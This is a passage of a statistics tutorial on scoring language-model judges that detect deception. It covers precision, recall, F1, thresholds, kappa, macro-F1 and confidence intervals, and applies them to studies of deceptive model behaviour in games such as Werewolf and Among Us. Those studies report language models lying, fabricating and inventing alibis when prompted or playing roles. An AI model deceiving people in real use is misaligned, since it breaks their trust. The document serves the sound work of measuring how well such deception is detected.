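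F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which lies closer to the smaller value than an ordinary average does. A judge with a precision of 1.0 and a recall of 0.1 has an ordinary average of 0.55 but an F1 of only 0.18. F1 is also the share of all slip labels, counting both the judge's and the reference's, that fall on turns where the two agree. Judge A gives 10 slip labels and the reference has 20, and 14 of these 30 labels fall on the seven turns where they agree, so A's F1 is 14/30, or 0.47. B's is 28/50, or 0.56.

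The same formulas give the scores for every label:

| Label | Support | A: precision | A: recall | A: F1 | B: precision | B: recall | B: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful | 800 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Lie | 140 | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| Designed slip | 20 | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| Unsupported fact | 40 | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.70 | 0.60 |

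A scores slightly higher than B on the two common labels but much lower on the two rare ones. B finds 12 more unsupported facts than A, and both judges have a precision of about 53% on that label. B also finds twice as many slips as A, but more than half of the cases it reports as slips are wrong.

Accuracy shows none of this. A scores 91.2% and B 89.9%, while a judge that labels everything "truthful" scores 80%. That judge has a recall of 1.0 and a precision of 0.80 on the truthful label, which gives a fairly high F1 of 0.89, but its recall on the other three labels is zero.

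Accuracy computed separately for the slip label is even more misleading. A is right about whether a turn is a slip on 98.4% of turns and B on 97.8%, but a judge that never uses the label is right on 98.0%, so B scores lower than a judge that detects no slips. True negatives, more than 960 for each judge, make up almost all of the score.

### What F1 leaves out

F1 avoids that problem by ignoring true negatives. *What the F-measure doesn't measure* (2015) counts this among the measure's flaws, because the score is the same however many true negatives there are. If B labels another 9,000 turns that contain no slips, and calls none of them a slip, its false-alarm rate on slips falls from 1.6% to 0.16%, but its F1 is still 0.56.

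*F∗: An Interpretable Transformation of the F-measure* (2020) defends the omission of true negatives for tasks such as fraud detection, where the legitimate transactions that a system does not flag are numerous and of little interest. Searching for slips is similar. The omission matters more when false accusations harm honest speakers. B attaches one of the three suspicious labels to 55 of the 800 truthful turns (6.9%), and A does this to 30 (3.8%). An evaluator who cares about this harm should report those rates, because readers cannot calculate them from the F1 scores.

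F1 also doesn't account for how much harm each kind of error does. On slips, A makes 13 misses and 3 false alarms, and B makes 6 misses and 16 false alarms. If a miss and a false alarm do equal harm, A is the better judge, with 16 errors to B's 22, although B has the higher F1. B makes 7 fewer misses but 13 more false alarms, so it is the better judge only if a miss does more than 13/7, or about 1.9, times as much harm as a false alarm.

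When the costs are only roughly known, an evaluator can use F-beta, which gives recall more or less weight:

F-beta = (1 + β²) × TP / ((1 + β²) × TP + β² × FN + FP)

With β = 1, this is F1. With β = 2, each miss adds four times as much to the denominator as a false alarm does, and with β = 0.5 it adds a quarter as much.

| Score for slips | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| F0.5 (favours precision) | 0.58 | 0.50 |
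| F1 | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| F2 (favours recall) | 0.39 | 0.64 |

F2 would suit a game designer who reads every reported slip and can dismiss a wrong one in seconds. F0.5 would suit a game that automatically tells the player when the suspect has slipped, because a false announcement makes the player look for a contradiction that doesn't exist.

*Qualitätsmaße binärer Klassifikationen im Bereich kriminalprognostischer Instrumente der vierten Generation* (2018), a German-language work on tools for predicting crime, instead expresses the weight as a number α between 0 and 1, where 1 gives precision alone, 0 gives recall alone and 0.5 gives F1. A and B tie at α = 2/3, with A ahead at higher values and B ahead at lower ones. An evaluator who chooses α after seeing the results can therefore choose the winner, which is a good reason to fix it beforehand.

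### When a score is undefined

Precision is undefined for a label that a judge never uses, because the formula divides by zero. Recall is undefined for a label with no true examples, for the same reason. F1 calculated from counts is undefined only when a label has no hits, misses or false alarms.

| Situation | Precision | Recall | F1 | Also report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The label has support, but the judge never uses it | Undefined | 0 | 0 | The number of misses |
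| The judge uses the label, but it has no support | 0 | Undefined | 0 | The number of false alarms |
| The label has no support and the judge never uses it | Undefined | Undefined | Undefined | The number of turns without a false alarm |

Software often reports an undefined score as 0. In scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, *sklearn.metrics.precision_recall_fscore_support* does this by default and prints a warning, which readers of the final table don't see. A recall of 0 then looks as if the judge missed every example of a label, when the test set contained none. *sklearn.metrics.f1_score* documents an option, available since version 1.3, that leaves undefined scores out of averages. This choice can change macro-F1, the unweighted mean of the F1 scores of all labels.

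Replacing an undefined score with 0 does more harm when a lower score is better. *The Optimal Input-Independent Baseline for Binary Classification* (2023) points out that a classifier can then improve its score by making the measure undefined. For example, if the measure is the share of a judge's slip labels that are wrong, a judge that never uses the slip label would get 0, a perfect score. The paper replaces undefined values with a constant that always puts the classifier at a disadvantage. That works for automatically ranking methods, but in a published table a dash and the raw counts are clearer.

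Undefined scores become common when an evaluator scores each conversation separately. At least 80 of the 100 constructed interrogations contain no slip, so slip recall is undefined for those. If the program fills in 0 and averages over conversations, even a perfect judge cannot score above 0.20. If it fills in 1, a judge that misses every slip scores at least 0.80. Adding up the counts from all conversations before calculating recall avoids both problems.

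### How precision depends on prevalence

A judge's precision on one set of turns can be a poor guide to its precision on another, even if it reads both equally well. Let *p* be the prevalence of a label, *r* the judge's recall and *f* its false-positive rate, in the usual sense of a row share. Among *N* turns, *Np* carry the label and the judge finds *rNp* of them. The other *N*(1 − *p*) turns produce *fN*(1 − *p*) false alarms. Precision is the first number divided by the sum of both, and *N* cancels out:

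precision = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

For slips, B's recall is 70% and its false-positive rate is 1.63%, while A's are 35% and 0.31% (3/980). With those rates held fixed, the scores change with prevalence as follows:

| Prevalence of slips | A: precision | A: F1 | B: precision | B: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.98 | 0.82 |
| 2% | 0.70 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| 0.2% | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.14 |

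B looks excellent on a test set where half the turns are slips, but when only 0.2% are, 12 of every 13 slips it reports are false alarms. B has a higher F1 than A when 2% of turns are slips, but a lower one at 0.2%, and the two tie at about 1%. An evaluator who builds a balanced test set to get more examples of a rare label may therefore choose the wrong judge for ordinary dialogue.

Recall and the false-positive rate are shares of row totals, so they are the two figures to reuse in another setting. The table also assumes that the mix of the other three labels stays the same, since B's false-positive rate would rise if lies made up more of that mix.

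*Confidently Deceptive* (Asad, Obadinma and colleagues, 2026) studies how much confidence language models express when they deceive. The judge, GPT-5-Nano, reads each question, the model's reasoning and its answer, and marks the response as deceptive or not. The paper compares the judge's labels with the majority label from human annotators, leaving out items marked "unclear".

| Label | Precision | Recall | F1 |
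|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive | 0.944 | 0.889 | 0.916 |
| Non-deceptive | 0.785 | 0.886 | 0.832 |

We can calculate the share of checked items that were deceptive from these scores, although the result is not a figure from the paper. Recall on non-deceptive items is 0.886, so the false-positive rate for "deceptive" is 0.114. Putting that rate, the precision of 0.944 and the recall of 0.889 into the formula and solving for *p* gives a prevalence of about 68%. We can confirm this with whole-number counts. The paper lists 231 items for this task, and of all possible confusion matrices with up to that many items, only one matches every published score after rounding. It has 136 hits, 17 misses, 8 false alarms and 62 responses correctly labelled non-deceptive, so 153 of its 223 items (68.6%) are deceptive.

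If 5% of responses were deceptive, the same error rates would give a precision of about 0.29. Among 1,000 responses, the judge would find about 44 of the 50 deceptive ones, but it would also flag about 109 of the 950 others. F1 would fall from 0.92 to 0.44. The validation therefore supports using this judge where deception is common, as it was in the prompts that asked for false answers, but gives much weaker support for using it to search for deception among mostly honest responses.

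The 0.29 figure is uncertain because the false-positive rate evidently varies with the material. On ThoughtCrime, one of the benchmarks, which presents ethically charged choices between two options, the judge flagged about 1 of 589 responses under the two prompts that did not ask for a false answer. A false-positive rate of 11.4% would have produced about 67 flags. Precision at 5% prevalence would be far higher than 0.29 on material that easy.

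Some of the 17 misses may also come from a difference in definitions. The researchers told annotators to call a response deceptive if it leaves a misleading impression, and not to infer intent, while the judge's instructions require evidence of intent to mislead.

The paper also compares GPT-5-Nano with three other models on 600 responses that have no human labels. F1 suits this comparison because swapping the judge and the reference swaps precision and recall but leaves F1 unchanged, so neither model has to count as correct. F1 for the deceptive label was 0.81 with Claude Sonnet 5, 0.79 with GPT-5.6 Luna and 0.59 with Gemini 3.8 Flash. Asad and colleagues note that these scores measure agreement between models, not accuracy.

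### High precision with poor detection

Prevalence also explains how a judge can have both high precision and low accuracy. In *WOLF*, Agarwal, Rana and colleagues (2025) had language models play 100 games of Werewolf. After each statement, the speaker privately recorded whether it was deceptive, and the other players gave their verdicts. Scored against the speakers' reports, these verdicts had a precision of 71–73% and an accuracy of 52%.

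In the paper's results, 1,228 of the 1,711 verdicts (72%) concerned statements that the speaker had called deceptive. A player who called every statement deceptive would therefore have a precision of 72%, a recall of 100% and an accuracy of 72%, so a precision above 70% does not show useful detection here. The players matched that precision but missed about half of the deceptive statements, which is why their accuracy was so low.

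These headline figures do not match the counts in the same summary row, which give an accuracy of 57%, a precision of 77% and a recall of 57%. Agarwal and colleagues state that all their metrics are averages over the 100 games, which may explain the difference. Even the higher precision figure is only 5 percentage points above the precision of flagging everything.

The prevalence of deception is uncertain. The abstract reports 7,320 statements, with werewolves deceiving in 31% of turns. The results section gives a total of 324 statements and lists 56 of 74 werewolf statements as deceptive by the speaker's own account. If 31% of the judged statements were deceptive, precision would be about 0.37, given the recall and false-positive rate implied by the counts.

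Recall for each type of deception gives another reason for doubt. On average, players flagged 57.5% of omissions and 40.1% of fabrications, but also 51.4% of the statements that speakers had called honest. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that fabrications are easier to spot than omissions, but their figures show the reverse. There were only 28 fabrications, so the ranking of the types is uncertain. Still, players flagged honest statements more often than fabrications, which a single precision figure for all types would not show. This pattern suggests that their verdicts followed something other than deception.

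### Moving the decision threshold

If a judge returns a score for each turn, such as an estimated probability that the turn is a slip, the evaluator has to choose a threshold at or above which turns get the label. Lowering the threshold can only add labelled turns, so recall rises or stays the same. Precision usually falls because the added turns have lower scores.

A and B are separate judges, but their results on slips resemble one judge at two thresholds. Suppose one judge produced A's 10 slip labels, 7 of them right, at a strict threshold and B's 30, 14 of them right, at a looser one, and that the 30 include all of the 10. Loosening the threshold would add 20 labels, 7 of them right, for a precision of 35%. That is below both the 70% at the strict threshold and the 47% overall at the looser one. The evaluator has to decide whether labels of that quality are worth having.

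Applying a label to more turns raises its F1 whenever the precision on those added turns is more than half the current F1. At an F1 of 0.47, more than 23.5% of the added labels must be correct. If the judge's scores are calibrated, so that about 30% of turns scored 0.3 really are slips, the threshold that maximises F1 is half the best F1 the judge can reach. A threshold of 0.5 would therefore maximise F1 only for a perfect judge.

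Many programs use a threshold of 0.5 by default. Husain and Saha (2026), in *How To Use Decision Models for Evals*, give the example of a model that scores every failure at 0.40 and every success at 0.10. A threshold of 0.30 would separate them perfectly, but the default would miss every failure. They tested six models that return such scores on 100 logs from an apartment-leasing agent, some of which contained errors such as failed bookings.

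Husain and Saha also warn against maximising F1 without setting minimum requirements. For an automated alert, they ask for at least 80% precision and 80% recall, and three of the six models could reach both at some threshold. They recommend choosing the threshold by five-fold cross-validation, which divides the labelled examples into five parts and tests each part with a threshold chosen on the other four. This guards against a threshold that works only on the examples used to choose it. But with 20 slips, each part would contain only four, so one more miss would lower that part's recall by 25 percentage points.

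An evaluator who knows how much worse a miss is than a false alarm can set the threshold directly. scikit-learn's *Tuning the decision threshold for class prediction* separates estimating a probability from deciding what to do with it. If the scores are calibrated and a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold that minimizes expected loss is 1/(1 + 4), or 0.2. This formula doesn't include prevalence, but the scores depend on it, so a judge calibrated on a balanced test set will overestimate the probability of slips in ordinary dialogue, where they are rarer.

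When a judge chooses among several labels, changing the threshold for one label also affects the others. In the constructed example, each extra "slip" label replaces a "truthful", "lie" or "unsupported fact" label. If it replaces a correct "lie" label, recall on lies falls. The evaluator should therefore recalculate the scores for every label after changing a threshold.

Most language-model judges return a label without a score. Telling the judge to use a label only in clear cases works like raising a threshold, but the evaluator can't set that threshold precisely. Running the judge several times gives more control. With five runs per turn, for example, the evaluator can require one vote, a majority or all five before labeling a turn "slip".

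Suppose the judge calls an obvious slip a slip in 95% of runs, a subtle one in 60% and a harmless turn in 30%. The chance that all five of five runs call it a slip is then 77%, 8% and 0.2%, respectively. Requiring unanimity therefore removes nearly all false alarms on harmless turns like this one, but it also misses almost all the subtle slips. It doesn't help with a harmless turn that the judge misreads every time. Majority voting is less strict. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), which tests judges on research and coding tasks, found that majority voting consistently improved results, though each added vote helped less.

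### Fewer false alarms at MagicSchool

*When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes a large-scale use of unanimous voting at MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for teachers and pupils. The company runs 21 evaluators, each a language-model judge that looks for one fault in a response, such as excessive praise, a factual error or an ungrounded claim. The evaluators don't look for deception, but the faults they look for are also rare, and their false alarms had become too numerous for analysts to review.

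If 1 response in 1,000 has a fault, a judge that catches every fault and wrongly flags 1% of the other responses has a precision of 9%, because its false positives outnumber its true positives by about ten to one.

The team made three changes. Most evaluators now run the same judge three to five times and flag a response only if every run finds the fault. The team also chose a judge model for each evaluator and softened many of the rubrics, for example by telling the judge to pass anything that is a matter of opinion. To measure the effect, the team applied the old and new evaluators to 2,482 synthetic test cases and checked the flags.

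| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Flags | 4,002 | 88 |
| Correct flags | 24 | 43 |
| False alarms | 3,978 | 45 |
| Precision per flag | 0.6% | 49% |

The improvement is too large to be an artefact, but the exact figures need some caution. The researchers checked the old flags with a mixture of fixed rules and human review, and the new ones entirely by hand. They also used the same 2,482 cases to choose the new settings, so precision on fresh cases may be lower. And because they changed several things at once, the results don't show how much repeated judging contributed. In an early trial on three evaluators, going from one run to three cut the number of flags by about 40% on average. One evaluator that still uses a single run went from flagging 11.28% of cases to flagging none. Rohlfs and colleagues believe the rubric changes caused most of the improvement.

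The per-flag precision also pools very different evaluators, much as accuracy pools labels. Before the changes, two evaluators, one for shallow answers and one for the mannerisms of AI writing, produced about 61% of all flags. After the changes, 30 of the 43 correct flags came from the two evaluators that check for truncated or malformed responses, which raised no false alarms. The other 19 evaluators raised 58 flags, of which 13 were correct, a precision of 22%. Eight evaluators flagged nothing, so their precision on these cases is undefined. They include the evaluator for ungrounded claims, which is the closest to a judge of unsupported facts.

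Recall is harder to establish because nobody labelled the cases that the evaluators passed. If the 43 correct flags found later are all genuine, the test cases contain at least 43 faults. The old evaluators correctly flagged 24, so their recall was at most 56%, assuming the two checks were equally strict. The new evaluators' recall could be anywhere up to 100%, since the number of faults they missed is unknown.

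The team therefore built a second set of 570 synthetic responses, each with a severe and unmistakable fault, with 12 to 79 responses per evaluator. After the changes, every evaluator caught all of its cases, whereas the evaluator for mathematical errors had previously caught only 73.3%. The set is a good check that evaluators with softer rubrics still catch severe faults. It also helped the team make individual decisions, such as rejecting a proposed rubric that passed a response ignoring a pupil's clear signs of distress.

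Recall on real failures may be below 100% even though all 570 cases were caught, because the researchers dropped borderline cases and kept only those on which human reviewers and several language-model judges agreed. That selection favours faults that such judges can detect and removes subtle ones, which unanimous voting is most likely to miss. An equivalent set for slips would contain suspects who flatly contradict themselves within two turns. A judge could catch all of them and still miss a slip that depends on a detail from twenty turns earlier.

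To estimate recall on ordinary failures, the team would have to label a random sample of the responses that the evaluators passed. This takes a lot of labelling when failures are rare. If 1 passed response in 500 contains a missed fault, a reviewer who reads 500 of them will find about one.

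## Averages over labels and other single scores

Judge A has the higher F1 on truthful turns and lies, and judge B on designed slips and unsupported facts. To rank the judges, an evaluator has to combine the per-label scores into one number, and the ranking depends on how much weight each label gets. The table gives six common scores for both judges and for a judge that labels every turn "truthful".

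| Score | Definition | A | B | Always "truthful" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Micro-F1 | F1 from the hits, misses and false alarms of all labels added together | 0.912 | 0.899 | 0.800 |
| Support-weighted F1 | Mean of the F1 scores, weighted by prevalence | 0.909 | 0.904 | 0.711 |
| Cohen's kappa | Agreement beyond chance, as a share of the most possible | 0.739 | 0.723 | 0 |
| Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) | Correlation between the judge's labels and the reference labels | 0.740 | 0.726 | Undefined |
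| Macro-F1 | Unweighted mean of the F1 scores | 0.669 | 0.720 | 0.222 |
| Balanced accuracy | Unweighted mean of the recalls | 0.641 | 0.783 | 0.250 |

Kappa and MCC both start from the agreement that would occur by chance if the judge kept its label totals but assigned the labels at random. For each label, the evaluator multiplies the share of turns with that reference label by the share to which the judge gives it, then adds up the products. For A, this gives

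chance agreement = 0.80 × 0.798 + 0.14 × 0.162 + 0.02 × 0.010 + 0.04 × 0.030 = 0.662.

The two scores are then

kappa = (accuracy − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

MCC = (accuracy − chance agreement) / √((1 − Σ*t*²)(1 − Σ*j*²))

where *t* is each label's share of the reference labels and *j* its share of the judge's labels. If the judge's totals match the reference totals, the two scores are equal. Here they are close for both judges.

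### Why accuracy and macro-F1 disagree

A leads on the first four scores and B on the last two. Accuracy counts every turn equally, so A's 32 extra correct answers on truthful turns and lies outweigh B's 19 extra on the 60 slips and unsupported facts.

Macro-F1 counts every label equally. A's F1 is higher by 0.012 on truthful turns and 0.021 on lies, while B's is higher by 0.093 on slips and 0.145 on unsupported facts, so B leads by 0.051 on average over the four labels. The 60 rare turns account for all of this lead. If B had given A's answers on those turns and its own on the other 940, its macro-F1 would be 0.601, and A would lead on all six scores.

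Balanced accuracy favours B even more strongly because it ignores precision, and B's weakness on slips is its false alarms. Opitz (2024) explains the weighting as a series of bets in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*. The judge stakes one coin on each turn, and a correct answer pays fair odds for the reference label. In the constructed example, a correct "truthful" pays 1.25 coins and a correct "slip" pays 50. After 1,000 turns, A would be about 1,563 coins ahead and B about 2,131, while a judge that always answers "truthful" would break even.

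Support-weighted F1 weights each label's F1 by the label's share of the turns. The weights here are 80%, 14%, 2% and 4%, so the score is close to accuracy. Opitz shows that support-weighted F1 can fall when a judge gets an additional turn right. This happens when the new turn has a label that the judge handles badly, because that label's low F1 then gets more weight.

### When micro-F1 equals accuracy

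If every turn has exactly one reference label and the judge gives exactly one label, each wrong answer is a miss for one label and a false alarm for another. A makes 88 errors, so it has 88 misses and 88 false alarms in total:

micro-F1 = (2 × 912) / (2 × 912 + 88 + 88) = 912/1,000

Reporting both accuracy and micro-F1 therefore adds nothing in this case.

Micro-averaged F1 need not equal accuracy when a turn can have several labels. Suppose the reference labels for a turn are "lie" and "designed slip", and the judge gives only "lie". That is one hit, one miss and no false alarms, so F1 on this turn is 2/3. Accuracy is 0 if the full set of labels must match, or 3/4 if each of the four possible labels counts as a separate yes-or-no decision.

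It also fails when the evaluator leaves "truthful" out of the sum and treats it as the absence of a label. A then gets 142 of its 202 suspicious labels right, and B gets 154 of its 235. With 200 suspicious turns in the reference, micro-F1 is 0.706 for A and 0.708 for B. This omission turns A's lead into a near tie, so a published micro-F1 needs a list of the labels it covers.

### Two formulas called macro-F1

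Papers use the name macro-F1 for two different scores. Some calculate F1 for each label and take the mean. Others average precision and recall over the labels and calculate one F1 from those two means.

| | Mean precision | Mean recall | Mean of the F1 scores | F1 of the means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.733 | 0.641 | 0.669 | 0.684 |
| B | 0.676 | 0.783 | 0.720 | 0.726 |

In *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, Opitz and Burst (2019) prove that the F1 of the means is never lower than the mean of the per-label F1 scores, and that the two are equal only if precision equals recall for every label. The gap, which can approach 0.5, arises because the F1 of the means multiplies each label's precision by the recall of every label. High precision on one label can then make up for low precision on another, even if the judge is poor at both labels.

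Their most extreme example has two labels and 10,200 items, of which the classifier gets 200 right. All 10,000 errors mistake the same label for the other. One label has a recall of 1 and a precision of about 0.01, and the other has a recall of about 0.01 and a precision of 1. Each label's F1 is 0.02, and so is their mean. But mean precision and mean recall are both 0.505, so the F1 of the means is 0.505. If the same number of errors is split evenly between the two directions, both formulas give 0.02.

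The formulas can also rank classifiers differently. In another of their examples, biasing a classifier towards one label raises the F1 of the means from 0.50 to 0.55 but lowers the mean of the F1 scores from 0.49 to 0.48. The effect is strongest for judges with one-sided errors, such as a judge that defaults to "lie". The errors of A and B are not one-sided enough to change their order, though B's lead shrinks from 0.051 to 0.042. Opitz and Burst recommend the mean of the F1 scores, and ask researchers to at least state which formula they used. "Macro-F1" here means the mean of the F1 scores.

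### Kappa and prevalence

Kappa can be low even when agreement is high, which is the first of two paradoxes that the physician Alvan Feinstein and the psychologist Domenic Cicchetti described in 1990. For example, suppose a judge with only two labels, "lie" and "truthful", gets 90% of each right and is tested on three sets of 1,000 turns.

| Prevalence of lies | Lies found | Lies missed | False alarms | Truthful turns right | Agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
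|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 450 | 50 | 50 | 450 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 10% | 90 | 10 | 90 | 810 | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| 2% | 18 | 2 | 98 | 882 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.24 |

The judge is equally accurate on every set, yet kappa falls from 0.80 to 0.24. When nearly all turns are truthful, two sets of labels agree often even if they are unrelated, so less of the judge's 90% agreement is beyond chance. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* plots the same effect for several levels of rater skill and shows that it becomes evident once the more common label makes up more than about 60% of cases. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* shows that kappa can even be negative, using a case in which all the agreement is on one label. If a judge misses the only lie in 100 turns and flags one truthful turn, it agrees on 98% of turns and has a kappa of −0.01.

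*Agreement between self-reported and general practitioner-reported chronic conditions among multimorbid patients* explains the second paradox, which is that chance agreement is lower, and kappa therefore higher, when the two raters' totals are lopsided in different ways. B raises more false alarms, so it labels only 765 turns "truthful", against 800 in the reference and 798 for A. This lowers its chance agreement to 0.636, compared with 0.662 for A. With A's chance agreement, B's kappa would be 0.70 instead of 0.72.

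*Measuring agreement among several raters* reports an objection to kappa by the statistician Kilem Gwet. Gwet argues that kappa should not estimate chance agreement from the overall share of each label, because that share comes from all the ratings, including those that involved no guessing. Gwet's alternative, AC1, stays close to the observed agreement when one label dominates.

The argument for kappa is that a score should depend on prevalence if it is meant to measure what the judge adds on this material. In the last row of the table, 98 of the judge's 116 lie labels are wrong, and a judge that never used the label would agree on 98% of turns instead of 90%. A drop in the score here reflects a real problem. AC1 rises from 0.80 in the first row to 0.89 in the last, and it would be 0.98 for the judge that never says "lie". For anyone looking for rare lies, AC1 ranks these two judges the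 wrong way round, and kappa is the better guide because it gives the judge that never says "lie" a 0.

This defence does not cover comparisons between datasets. The same judge could have a kappa of 0.80 on one set and 0.24 on another, so a lower kappa alone cannot show that the judge got worse. The fall from 0.73 to 0.39 that Luikham found on strongly altered responses may partly reflect a different mix of labels. Row shares would separate that effect from a real decline in the judge. Comparing A with B is safer because both are scored against the same reference labels, so only their own totals can distort the result.

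### What averages reveal about 23 kinds of deceptive act

In *Lies We Can See*, Ahn, Kim and colleagues (2026) had language models that can process images play the hidden-role game *Among Us* inside Minecraft. Two of the eight players are imposters who kill the others and try to avoid being voted out. The researchers defined 23 kinds of deceptive act, such as pretending to do a task or inventing an alibi, and used the model Qwen3.6-27B as a judge to find them in game logs.

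Measured against human labels on 48 games, the judge had a micro-F1 of 0.783 and a support-weighted F1 of 0.792, compared with 0.805 and 0.864 between two human annotators. Each score is the average of separate scores for each imposter. It is unclear how many games the comparison between annotators covers, since the paper mentions both the full 48 and a subset of 10.

Micro-F1 differs from accuracy here because one utterance can count as several acts and most steps of the game contain none. The scores also allow for small timing errors, since the matching procedure can pair the judge's and annotator's marks when they record the same act by the same player at slightly different steps. The kappa of 0.709 does not allow for such errors, because it compares a yes-or-no decision for each of the 23 acts at every step. Kappa's correction for chance is essential here because nearly all of those decisions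 are "no", so even a judge that found nothing would have close to 100% plain agreement with the annotator.

Both averages near 0.79 give little information about the rarest acts. Across 192 games, the judge reported 11,183 acts, and the three most common kinds made up half of them. The four rarest were sacrificing a teammate according to plan (1), phrases such as "trust me" (19), voting against one's own stated position (24) and calling a meeting to spread confusion (25). Together they make up 0.6% of the total.

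If the human labels had those same shares, raising the judge's F1 on all four acts from 0 to 1 would increase the weighted average by only about 0.006, but would increase a macro-F1 over 23 acts by 0.17. The true weights may differ, because the counts come from the judge, and an act it usually misses will look rarer than it is.

Per-act scores would settle the matter, but the paper's validation includes none. The dataset's page on Hugging Face lists the judge's findings for 576 games but no human labels to score them against. Human checks of the categories also provide the least evidence for the rare acts. Ahn and colleagues asked a third annotator, who had not seen their scheme, to develop a new one from five games. This annotator's categories left out four of the original acts. All four were rare, and two never occurred in those games.

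The missing scores matter for at least one of the findings. Ahn and colleagues report that equivocation makes up only about 0.6% of acts, whereas earlier work on a text-only version of the game found that it dominated. A judge with poor recall on equivocation would also produce a low figure. Micro-F1 limits how large that error could be. If the judge and the humans labelled about the same number of acts, the judge missed roughly 22% of the human-labelled ones. Even if every miss were an equivocation, equivocation would make up about a fifth of all acts. Micro-F1 is therefore evidence that equivocation doesn't dominate, but it cannot distinguish a true share of 0.6% from one of 5%.

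The choice of average also affected which judge looked best. Ahn and colleagues compared five models on two further games, played by Qwen3.6-27B:

| Judge | Kappa | Micro-F1 | Weighted F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.623 | **0.703** | 0.701 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | **0.661** | 0.685 | 0.758 |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.469 | 0.693 | **0.793** |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.315 | 0.631 | 0.699 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.440 | 0.617 | 0.631 |

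In the two games, a different judge came first on each of the three scores. Two games are too few for a reliable ranking, and Qwen3.6-27B came first on all three scores in the 48 main games. But GLM-5.2's results point to a weakness of weighted F1. When an imposter never commits a certain act according to the human labels, that act has a weight of zero. The judge can then falsely report the act without lowering weighted F1, although each false report lowers micro-F1. This may be why GLM-5.2's weighted F1 is 0.10 higher than its micro-F1. This weakness would also make weighted F1 especially unsuitable for detecting false alarms on rare acts.

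### Macro-F1 as a headline score

The main argument for macro-F1 is that it shows failures that accuracy hides. The judge that labels everything "truthful" scores 0.80 on accuracy but only 0.22 on macro-F1. An evaluator who built a test with four labels presumably wants to know how well a judge handles all four, so it matters a lot that B labelled 42 of the 60 rare turns correctly and A only 23. Unlike balanced accuracy, macro-F1 also penalises a judge that finds slips by applying the label too freely.

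The drawback is that a few turns can decide which judge scores higher. If B had mistaken six of its 14 correctly identified slips for lies, its macro-F1 would be 0.667 and A would lead with 0.669. Those six turns are 0.6% of the test. Correcting one slip that B calls a lie raises B's macro-F1 about nine times as much as correcting one truthful turn that B calls a lie. The section "Uncertainty and sampling when a label is rare" shows how unstable this makes the score.

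Because macro-F1 gives each label equal weight, the evaluator's choice of labels can also change the result considerably, even when the judges' answers stay the same. If the evaluator merges slips and unsupported facts into one label, B's lead in macro-F1 falls from 0.051 to 0.032. If the evaluator also merges in lies, leaving only "truthful" and "not truthful", A leads by 0.910 to 0.890. Splitting a rare label in two would double its weight relative to each of the other labels.

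Macro-F1 does not treat the labels entirely equally either. Opitz points out that it still depends on their prevalence, because precision does. He suggests first rescaling the confusion matrix so that every label has the same number of turns. On the rescaled matrices, A has a macro-F1 of 0.617 and B has 0.783, so B's lead more than triples. The rescaled score suits comparisons across datasets with different mixtures of labels. It would mislead a game designer about ordinary interrogations, where slips are rare and B's false alarms outnumber its hits.

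Opitz also reviewed how shared tasks, in which research teams compete on the same data, choose their scores. Many organisers justify macro-F1 only by noting that the classes are imbalanced. That is a weak reason, since imbalance does not determine how much a rare label should count. If slips are the reason for running the test, F1 on slips is a better headline score than any average. Macro-F1 makes sense when the evaluator cares equally about each label. It should then appear next to the per-label scores and their support, so that readers can see which turns produced it.

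## Uncertainty and sampling when a label is rare

Macro-F1 gives the 20 designed slips as much weight as the 800 truthful turns, although 20 turns provide far less evidence about a judge. Judge A found 7 of the 20 slips, a recall of 35%, and finding two more would have raised its recall to 45%. Recall is calculated only from turns whose reference label is "slip", so the label's support limits how much an evaluator can learn about it. The other 980 turns do not reduce the uncertainty in this figure, and adding 10,000 truthful turns would not either.

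A confidence interval shows how large this uncertainty is. To calculate one, we treat the test turns as a sample from a larger population, such as all the interrogations that the same authors and suspect model might produce. If we drew many samples and calculated a 95% interval from each, about 95% of the intervals should contain the population's true value.

### The Wilson interval

For a score that is a simple share, *k* out of *n*, the Wilson interval is a good choice:

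centre = (*k* + *z*²/2) / (*n* + *z*²)

half-width = *z* × √(*k*(*n* − *k*)/*n* + *z*²/4) / (*n* + *z*²)

For a 95% interval, *z* is 1.96 and *z*² is about 3.84. The formula in effect adds almost four imaginary turns, half of them hits and half misses, which pulls the centre towards 0.5. For A's slip recall of 7/20, the calculation is

centre = (7 + 1.92) / (20 + 3.84) = 0.374

half-width = 1.96 × √(4.55 + 0.96) / 23.84 = 0.193

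so the interval runs from 0.18 to 0.57. The table gives the interval for each judge's recall on every label, with a third decimal so that readers can check the arithmetic.

| Label | Support | A: recall | A: 95% interval | B: recall | B: 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful | 800 | 0.963 | 0.947–0.974 | 0.931 | 0.912–0.947 |
| Lie | 140 | 0.850 | 0.782–0.900 | 0.800 | 0.726–0.858 |
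| Unsupported fact | 40 | 0.400 | 0.263–0.554 | 0.700 | 0.546–0.819 |
| Designed slip | 20 | 0.350 | 0.181–0.567 | 0.700 | 0.481–0.855 |

For precision, *n* is the number of turns to which the judge gave the label, so there is little evidence about the precision of a judge that rarely uses it. Judge A used "slip" only 10 times and was right 7 times, so its precision of 0.70 has an interval of 0.40 to 0.89. Judge B used it 30 times and was right 14 times, which gives an interval of 0.30 to 0.64.

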